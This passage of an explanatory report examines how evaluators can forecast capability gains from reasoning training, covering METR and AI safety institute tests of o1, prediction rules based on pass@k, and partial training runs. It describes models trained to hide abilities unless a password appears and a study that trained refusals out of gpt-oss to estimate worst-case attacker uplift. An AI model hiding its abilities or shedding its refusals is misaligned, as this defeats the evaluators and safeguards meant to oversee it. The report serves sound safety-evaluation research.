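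The experiment is weaker evidence for this second reading than it may seem. Much of the 26 points probably came from teaching a base model to follow instructions and use tools, a gain that a developer can get only once. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thought more work would have narrowed the gap. It also did not run the base model in the better scaffolds, so nobody can calculate what share of the post-training gain a scaffold alone would have recovered.

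METR gave reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low. They might be too high because it chose tasks at a difficulty where these agents would differ, and dropped some groups of tasks if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo never succeeded at them. They might be too low because OpenAI had probably already optimised its models for tasks like these, leaving more room for improvement on dangerous ones. METR also lacked access to the weights, so it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, which could train models to imitate examples but did not offer reinforcement learning. METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained, and says in its project summary that the results support only "very approximate estimates" of performance after more elicitation.

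### How o1 did on agent tasks

OpenAI released o1-preview six months later. METR tested it on agent tasks and found that it did no better than the best public model. Yet METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what o1-preview could do. When METR later evaluated the full o1, it had to adapt its scaffold to the model.

The US and UK AI safety institutes met the same problem when they jointly tested o1 before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the early version they received made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. They changed the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, testing these fixes on a separate set of tasks. Even so, they thought a version of o1 with better tool use might score higher.

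The institutes compared o1 with GPT-4o, o1-preview and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives o1's score and the best score among the other models. Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking contests. In MLAgentBench, the agent has to improve a machine-learning program. Scores run from 0% for the starting program to 100% for the best human result.

| Test | Attempts | Best other model | o1 |
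|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Ten, at least one correct | 35% | 45% |
| Cybench | One | 30% | 35% |
| UK hacking tasks, technical non-expert level | Ten, at least one correct | 90% | 79% |
| UK hacking tasks, apprentice level | Ten, at least one correct | 46% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench | One | 49% | 48% |
| UK software engineering tasks | One | 67% | 50% |
| UK general reasoning tasks | One | 58% | 57% |

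o1's 10-point lead on Cybench amounts to four challenges. On the other tests, o1 tied with the best earlier model or did worse. These results alone would have given an evaluator little reason to think that reasoning training had changed much.

However, "the best other model" sometimes had reasoning training itself, and it sometimes came from a developer other than OpenAI. On MLAgentBench, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview both scored 49%, while GPT-4o scored 24%. Our evaluator wants to know how much a given developer's chat model will improve, so the relevant gain is the 24 points between GPT-4o and o1 (standard error about 7 points). Some of that gain may come from better pretraining, but the tie with Anthropic's model does not show that reasoning training failed to help.

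The institutes also limited their agents to 100 messages per attempt on Cybench and MLAgentBench, and both spent far less than a person's time on the same tasks would have cost. They warned that their results might therefore understate what the models could do. Their error bars did not include the effect of using a different scaffold.

Under METR's guidelines, o1's faulty tool calls would count as spurious failures, which evaluators should fix before trusting the score. The guidelines also say that a new model should not be noticeably worse than earlier ones at basic skills such as following a tool's format. If it is, a low score is ambiguous, because nobody knows how much further fixes would raise it. This helps explain why METR could not set a bound on o1-preview's capabilities, even though the model did not beat a public model on agent tasks.

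The tasks developers rewarded in training may explain the rest. R1-Zero improved far more on competition mathematics than on repairing real software, which played little part in its training. OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to show whether the same is true of o1.

### Were the margins large enough?

Turning METR's results into a fixed number of points gives a rough test of the margins an evaluator might have chosen, though METR never proposed doing this. She could have added 8 points, the gain METR measured from scaffolding. More cautiously, she could have added 16, about the top of the 95% range for that gain if the errors in the two scores were independent. Or she could have added 26, the full gain METR attributed to OpenAI's post-training.

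The table applies these margins to GPT-4o's scaffolded scores. The AIME and USACO scores come from the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

| Test | GPT-4o in a scaffold | Plus 8 | Plus 16 | Plus 26 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 2022 to 2024 | 16% | 24% | 32% | 42% | 44% (o1-preview) |
| USACO | 22% | 30% | 38% | 48% | 45% (o1-preview) |
| MLAgentBench | 24% | 32% | 40% | 50% | 48% (o1) |

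A margin based on scaffolding would have been too small on all three tests. The 26-point margin would have been enough on two of them and slightly too small on AIME. It would have been far too small for the full o1, which scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, where GPT-4o scored 13% even with a vote over 64 samples. If the evaluator had started from the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, she would have needed no margin on MLAgentBench. Whether a margin is enough therefore depends on the starting model as well as the type of task.

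Anthropic set its buffers in effective compute, so they are easier to compare with Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning training was equivalent to about ten times the training compute. Taken at face value, a tenfold gain exceeds the sixfold buffer of 2023 and the fourfold increase that METR allowed for, but not by much. In the invented family used earlier, the model that starts at 43% would score only about 5 points higher with ten times the compute than with six. But Ho and Berg's highest estimates were near 100 times, far beyond either allowance.

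The comparison also assumes that gains on mathematics and science questions, which Ho and Berg's estimates come from, carry over to the skills Anthropic wanted to measure, such as helping someone make a weapon or spreading across computers without human help. A gain equivalent to ten times the compute on AIME could be equivalent to two times or fifty times on such tasks. The comparison further assumes that the tests before training missed the whole gain, although a good scaffold might already have captured some of it. Finally, it treats the estimate as describing a single Anthropic model, although most of the models behind the estimate came from OpenAI.

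Anthropic's buffer only had to last until the next test. If Anthropic had trained one of its own models to reason and found a tenfold gain, the 2024 policy would have called for a full new assessment, because the gain was well above the fourfold threshold. The size of the buffer matters more when nobody repeats the test, for example if someone steals the weights and trains the model further, or when gains come quickly. OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that the institutes tested on 6 August 2024 and o1-preview 37 days later, so the whole change could easily have happened between two tests three months apart.

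### Did scaffolding mislead evaluators?

METR's stated aims give some support to the charge that it did. METR wanted a score that reflected what a model could do with plausible improvements after training. When it explained the safety margin, it named two sources of later gains: outsiders who might obtain the model, and the developer's own work before the next evaluation. Reasoning training was an example of the second, and it took little compute compared with pretraining. The best measurement at the time suggested that a well-tuned model had little room for further gains, and an evaluator who believed this would have chosen too small a margin for mathematics. Better scaffolds would not have revealed the mistake, since GPT-4o remained far behind o1-preview on AIME even with the best scaffolds tried.

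Neither METR nor Anthropic offered a scaffolded score as a limit on what further training could do. METR told evaluators to fine-tune a model before testing it, and its experiment suggested that this step matters. METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain and had described in advance the kind of general reasoning improvement its method might miss. Anthropic wrote that nobody could set a true upper bound and planned to repeat its tests as models improved. When o1 arrived, METR and the two institutes tested it as a new model rather than relying on results for GPT-4o. It is hard to identify a decision that went wrong because someone trusted a scaffolded score.

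The defence is convincing for the score, but less so for the margin. METR and Anthropic both intended the margin to cover improvements that nobody had yet made, including some from training, but they had almost no data on how large those might be. METR could measure the effect of changing the prompts, the tools and the choice between candidate actions, while OpenAI could also change the weights by reinforcement learning. An evaluator can set a generous margin against ordinary users because she can give herself advantages they lack, such as a model that does not refuse requests. But an outside evaluator is at a disadvantage when the margin must also cover a developer's next training run. To base that margin on evidence, she would need the results of earlier training runs, or enough access to the model to carry out a small one herself.

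## Which measurements taken before training predict the result?

A measurement is useful as a forecast only if someone has compared it with what training later achieved. Since 2025, several groups have done this by measuring open models before reinforcement learning and testing them again afterwards. Some tried to predict the score after training, while others tried to predict only which version of a model, or which problems, would improve most. Each forecast should at least beat a simple guess, such as no change.

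### Counting training as extra samples

Sun and colleagues looked for a rule that converts the effect of training into a number of extra samples. They used SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of open models before and after one kind of reinforcement learning. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the six others had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The tests were MATH500, AIME, GPQA Diamond and the instruction-following test IFEval.

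The main base model answered the MATH500 problems under 24 ordinary sampling settings, as well as with tree search and methods that rewrite part of an answer. With up to four attempts per problem, the trained model scored higher than the base model under all 24 settings. With 16 attempts, the base model matched or beat the trained model under 13 of the 24.

The rule estimates how many base-model samples are worth as much as a given number of samples from the trained model:

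N_base ≈ α × N_trained^β.

The multiplier α is the number of base samples that one trained sample is worth. The exponent β sets how quickly the number of samples the base model needs to match the trained model grows as the trained model gets more attempts. If β is 1, the ratio of base samples to trained samples stays the same, and if β is less than 1, the ratio falls as attempts increase. Sun and colleagues used a β of 0.6 for MATH500, 1 for GPQA and IFEval, and 0 for AIME.

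For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, α is 2.64. The study covered only budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples, so the last step is to round to the nearest of these.

| Samples from the trained model | 2.64 × N^0.6 | Samples from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.07 | 8 |
| 8 | 9.19 | 8 |
| 16 | 13.93 | 16 |

To forecast the trained model's pass@1, an evaluator would measure the base model's pass@2. If the base model solved 70% of the problems within two attempts, she would predict that the trained model solves 70% in one. She would also have to choose a sampling setting for the base model by looking for settings that behave like the best one found for the main model. Because of the rounding, the forecasts for four and eight attempts are identical.

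### How accurate the rule was

On the main model, the forecasts missed the trained scores by 3.4 percentage points on average. The error was 1.1 points on MATH500 and 6.8 on GPQA. A forecast that training would change nothing would have missed by 8.1 points on average, more than twice as much.

However, a much simpler baseline called "base greedy" did just as well on the main model. Greedy decoding means the model always takes its most likely next token. On the three tests where Sun and colleagues could compare the two, both missed by 3.7 points on average. The rule had a clearer advantage across all seven models, where base greedy missed by about 7 points on average.

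The next table shows how the error across the seven models depended on what the forecaster knew.

| How the forecaster sets α | Average error |
|---|---|
| From the target model's MATH500 results before and after training | 4.4 points |
| From the target base model, using trained versions of other models as a guide | 4.2 points |
| From the target base model's samples on the training problems alone | 5.1 points |

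The second row is close to our evaluator's situation, since she has no trained version of the model she is testing. Sun and colleagues say the method in the last row uses no reinforcement learning data, which is true of α. But they reused the exponents and the way of choosing a sampling setting that they had worked out with a trained version of the main model, so someone who had never seen a trained model could not have made the same forecast.

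The choice of sampling setting affected the forecast's accuracy more than the formula for the number of samples did. In a separate check on 23 model-test pairs, the full method had an average error of 4.5 points. The error rose to 5.6 when Sun and colleagues gave the base model the same number of samples as the trained one instead of using the formula, and to 7.2 when they kept the formula but used the trained model's default setting. For the main model on GPQA and IFEval, the formula gives both models the same number of samples, so the forecast depends entirely on the setting.

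The rule was also less accurate at larger sampling budgets. When Sun and colleagues extended the tests to 64 samples, and to 256 on AIME, the rule's average error for the main model rose to 5.0 points and its error on AIME rose to 12.5. With an exponent of 0, the rule always predicts the base model's pass@2 on AIME, however many attempts the trained model gets.

Most of the evidence comes from one training recipe. Sun and colleagues also applied the rule to three models trained in other ways, including Open Reasoner Zero and Oat-Zero, with errors of 3.3 to 4.9 points. On four new tests the average error was 5.0 points, but for one small model on a school mathematics contest it was 13.5 points. They did not test very long training runs, and they warn against using the rule as a general predictor of scores after training. They recommend re-estimating the exponents and multipliers for another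 recipe.

The gains in this study were also small. The trained Qwen2.5-7B solved only 6.7% of the AIME problems in one attempt, whereas R1-Zero's score on AIME rose by 62 points. The rule's average error was 3 to 5 points on gains of about 8, so we can infer little about how accurate it would be for a gain of 60.

### Choosing the best starting point

A developer often has several versions of a model and wants to know which one to train further. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, studied this choice with models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They fine-tuned each model on worked solutions, varying the number and length of the solutions and the number of passes through them. Then they applied the same reinforcement learning to every version and measured the average score on seven mathematics tests.

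The model version that scored best before reinforcement learning was often not the best afterwards. Training for more passes over the same solutions kept raising the earlier score but reduced the gain from reinforcement learning. Training on short solutions had a similar effect.

Pass@64 predicted the final score better than pass@1 did. The table gives the rank correlation between each measurement and the final score, where 1 means the two order the versions identically. It also gives R², the share of the variation in final scores that a straight-line forecast explains.

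| Model and what varied | Rank correlation, pass@1 | Rank correlation, pass@64 | R², pass@1 | R², pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, amount of fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, amount of fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Llama, choice of solutions | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, choice of solutions | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss, which measures how badly a model predicts solutions it has not seen, predicted the result about as well when only the amount of fine-tuning varied, with an R² of 0.88 for Llama and 0.79 for Mistral. It does not work for comparing versions trained on different kinds of solutions, since a version can have a low loss just because the test solutions resemble the ones it learned from.

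To get the R² figures, Kang and colleagues fitted a line to the results of half the versions after reinforcement learning, then used it to predict the scores of the other half. An evaluator can rank versions by pass@64 without any training runs, but needs some to turn pass@64 into a predicted score. The Qwen3 versions all ended up with similar scores after reinforcement learning, so ranking them would have been of little use.

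Before the forecast began, these models had also been trained on long reasoning in solutions written by reasoning models, unlike the chat model our evaluator had in mid-2024.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, saved copies during pretraining, and applied reinforcement learning to those copies. Copies with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and MATH. Bansal and colleagues suggest using pass@k as a check, which takes little compute, of whether reinforcement learning will work.

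Bansal and colleagues also found that a high starting score need not mean a large gain, since the larger model started higher on MATH than the smaller one but did not gain more from training. Adding mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased its gain substantially. Some of the earliest copies improved in one training run and failed in another that differed only in random seed. The paper reports the successful runs for these copies, which probably makes the outcome look more predictable than it was.

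### Predicting which problems will improve

Forecasts for individual problems could help evaluators see which abilities are likely to change. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tested such forecasts on 18 trained models, most of them released by other groups. Eight were trained from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Duan focused on competition problems that the starting model solved at least once, but in no more than about 10% of attempts.

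No forecast can predict the part of a gain that comes from luck in a particular training run. Duan therefore estimated how well the best possible forecast could do.

1. He split the training runs into two halves and averaged each problem's gain within each half.
2. He calculated the correlation r between the two sets of averages.
3. He used r to estimate the reliability of the average over all runs, R = 2r/(1 + r).
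4. The highest correlation that a forecast could be expected to reach is √R, which he calls the noise ceiling.

If r is 0.68, for example, R is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90. Duan found ceilings of about 0.9 for both starting models, so independent training runs from the same model mostly improved the same problems. The gains were much less similar between the two models, with a correlation of only 0.25 on problems that both could sometimes solve.

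The starting model's success rate correlated only weakly with the gains, at 0.19 and 0.29 for the two models. The success rate of a larger model from the same family correlated more strongly, at 0.52 and 0.45. The best forecast from any measurement available before training explained only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in the gains. The same measurements explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, because a model that does relatively well on a problem before training tends to do well afterwards too. A forecast of final scores can therefore look accurate even if it predicts little of the gain from training.

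Duan then tested whether one trained model's gains could predict another's. He compared the gains of a model that a different group had trained from the same starting point with the gains in a new run.

| Forecast of a new run's gains | R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| One existing trained model | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| All measurements before training, combined | 0.33 | 0.17 |

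Part of the existing model's advantage is artificial, because Duan used the same estimate of the starting score to calculate both sets of gains. If that estimate is too low by chance, both gains look too large. When he used separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than those of the alternatives he tested in the same way.

This method works only when someone has already trained the same starting model, so it would not have helped our evaluator in mid-2024. If the low agreement between the two small models also holds for larger ones, the problems on which one company's model improved would be a poor guide to which problems another company's model would improve on.

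### When no sample succeeds

Pass@k cannot distinguish between models that never solve a problem. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore proposes also testing whether the model can carry out each step of a solution separately. A model that can do every step but cannot combine them may need different training from one that cannot do one of the steps.

Qu tested the idea on an artificial task with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from nine to zero. Applying them in turn to 52814 gives 28145 and then 58145. Qu prepared 18 versions of three small models, which differed in the operations they had practised and how many combined examples they had seen. He sampled each version 64 times on each of 150 new problems, then gave every version the same reinforcement learning.

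Pass@64 before training predicted the ranking after training well. Among the nine versions that solved at least one problem before training, the order by pass@64 matched the order by pass@1 after training, except for one swap near the bottom. Of the nine versions that solved nothing before training, eight still solved nothing afterward.

The ninth, a version of Gemma, went from zero to 47.6%. It could do both operations separately, but so could two other models that did not improve. According to its logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the test problems were equally hard, the chance of no success on 150 of them was about 64%. A larger test would probably have shown that the model could sometimes solve the task.

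In all ten versions that improved, pass@1 after training was also higher than pass@64 before training, so pass@64 was not an upper bound on the result. One version of Qwen3 rose from a pass@64 of 18% to a pass@1 of 45%. In the mathematics experiments of Yue and colleagues, by contrast, the base model's pass@256 stayed far above the trained model's pass@1. The difference may come from the artificial task, in which a model can solve every problem by learning one short procedure.

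Testing the steps separately did little to improve the prediction. Some versions failed almost every test of the second operation alone but used it correctly in complete solutions, and their scores rose after training. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that the second measurement predicts anything pass@k does not.

### Running part of the training

A developer can begin the reinforcement learning and extend the curve of scores. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes experiments in which the score after C units of compute followed an S-shaped curve. As given in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the formula is

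score = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where r₀ is the starting score, A is the level at which the curve flattens, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A run that improves quickly at first can still flatten at a low level, so the formula separates speed from the final level.

Suppose r₀ is 20%, A is 70%, B is 1 and C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours (hours on one processor). The S-curve then gives scores of 30% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 45% after 4,000 and 60% after 16,000. A straight line on a logarithmic compute scale, rising 15 points with each fourfold increase, passes through the same three points. At 256,000 GPU-hours, the S-curve gives 69% and the line gives 90%. Someone with only the first three points could not tell which forecast was right.

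*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to Qwen3-14B's scores from the first 200 training steps and extended them to step 350. Both curves matched the scores from those 200 steps well, although only the S-curve has an upper limit.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The S-curve study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, and most of its fits left out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run because the earliest scores were unreliable. A trial on a small model also may not give the right limit for a large one. In the study, a larger model needed only one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute to overtake an 8-billion-parameter model.

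Developers who already have models trained for other rewards may be able to approximate the model that a new reward would produce without a new training run. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) does this by combining the existing models' output probabilities. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, theory gives the right combination.

### Fine-tuning to find a ceiling

A much smaller training job may be enough to show that a model can learn to reason at length. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 29 of R1's solutions recovered a substantial part of a reasoning model's performance. The same fine-tuning produced small gains or losses in the 1.5B and 7B versions. If a small model does not improve, an evaluator therefore cannot conclude that reinforcement learning would fail too.

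R1 was not yet available in mid-2024, so our evaluator would have had to write such examples herself or find another model that could. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, identified the same weakness before o1 appeared. They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, but Greenblatt and Roger warned that it may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task.

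Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations if a program can check the answers. Before OpenAI released the weights of its reasoning model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers used reinforcement learning to estimate how dangerous other people could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computation but could not build such a model from scratch.

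The researchers first rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and solve tasks related to biological threats, including finding errors another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges.

The training raised the biology scores considerably, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. Without this training, the released model scored zero on one test of biological threat planning solely because it refused. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It still did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the trained model did not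 reach the "High" level of risk in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the original model's weights.

Scaffolding contributed very little in Wallace and colleagues' study. Majority voting over several answers did not improve the trained model's scores on two biology tests. For cybersecurity, they briefly tried scaffolds and supervised fine-tuning but found that they helped little, so they relied on reinforcement learning.

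OpenAI's estimate applies to an attacker with the assumed budget and the training methods of 2025. The model had also been through extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment, and Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic changes in its general ability. The experiment therefore tested how much more an attacker could get from a reasoning model, rather than how much a chat model would gain by becoming one. To measure that gain for GPT-4o in mid-2024, OpenAI would have had to apply its new reasoning training to GPT-4o, in effect building an early reasoning model.

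### What an evaluator can do through an API

Outside evaluators can often use a model only through an API, which takes prompts and returns the model's answers. The table compares what the main methods require. Its figures come from the studies and are mostly for small models.

| Method | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Convert base samples with Sun and colleagues' rule | Base-model samples, an answer key, and values of α and β | About 5 GPU-hours to sample a 7-billion-parameter model under 24 settings |
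| Measure pass@64 | Samples and an answer key | 256 answers per problem in Kang and colleagues' tests |
| Measure held-out loss | The model's probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies | One reading of each solution |
| Compare with an existing trained model | Samples from both models and an answer key | A few dozen answers per problem from each |
| Fine-tune on a few solutions | Weights or a fine-tuning service, and good solutions to imitate | 29 solutions in one experiment |
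| Extend a partial training run | Weights, training software and automatically checked problems | At least about 1,500 GPU-hours |
| Train for the worst case | The same, plus specialist data and expertise | Millions of dollars |

The rule takes little compute to apply because it uses only ordinary sampling. Sun and colleagues used 461 GPU-hours on their main model and test, nearly all of them for tree search and similar methods that the final rule does not use.

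Our evaluator can use an API to measure pass@k on tasks that have an answer key, then rank the models available to her. If a developer offers both a chat model and a reasoning model trained from it, the evaluator can measure the gain on her own tasks and use it as a rough guide to the next training run from the same starting model. With several such pairs, she could also check whether the chat models' pass@k would have predicted the reasoning models' scores.

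An evaluator with only API access usually cannot sample from the base model, which Sun and colleagues' rule requires. If the API does not return token probabilities, she cannot measure held-out loss either. A model that refuses dangerous requests may score zero on the tasks she cares about, as gpt-oss did, and many of those tasks have no answer key. If the provider offers fine-tuning, she can try teaching the model from a few solutions, but the service may only allow training the model to imitate examples, as METR found in 2024.

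She can write the test problems, keep them out of the training data, and ask the developer to report the model's scores on them at several points during a small training run. She needs the developer's help because she cannot run even a short part of its reinforcement learning herself.
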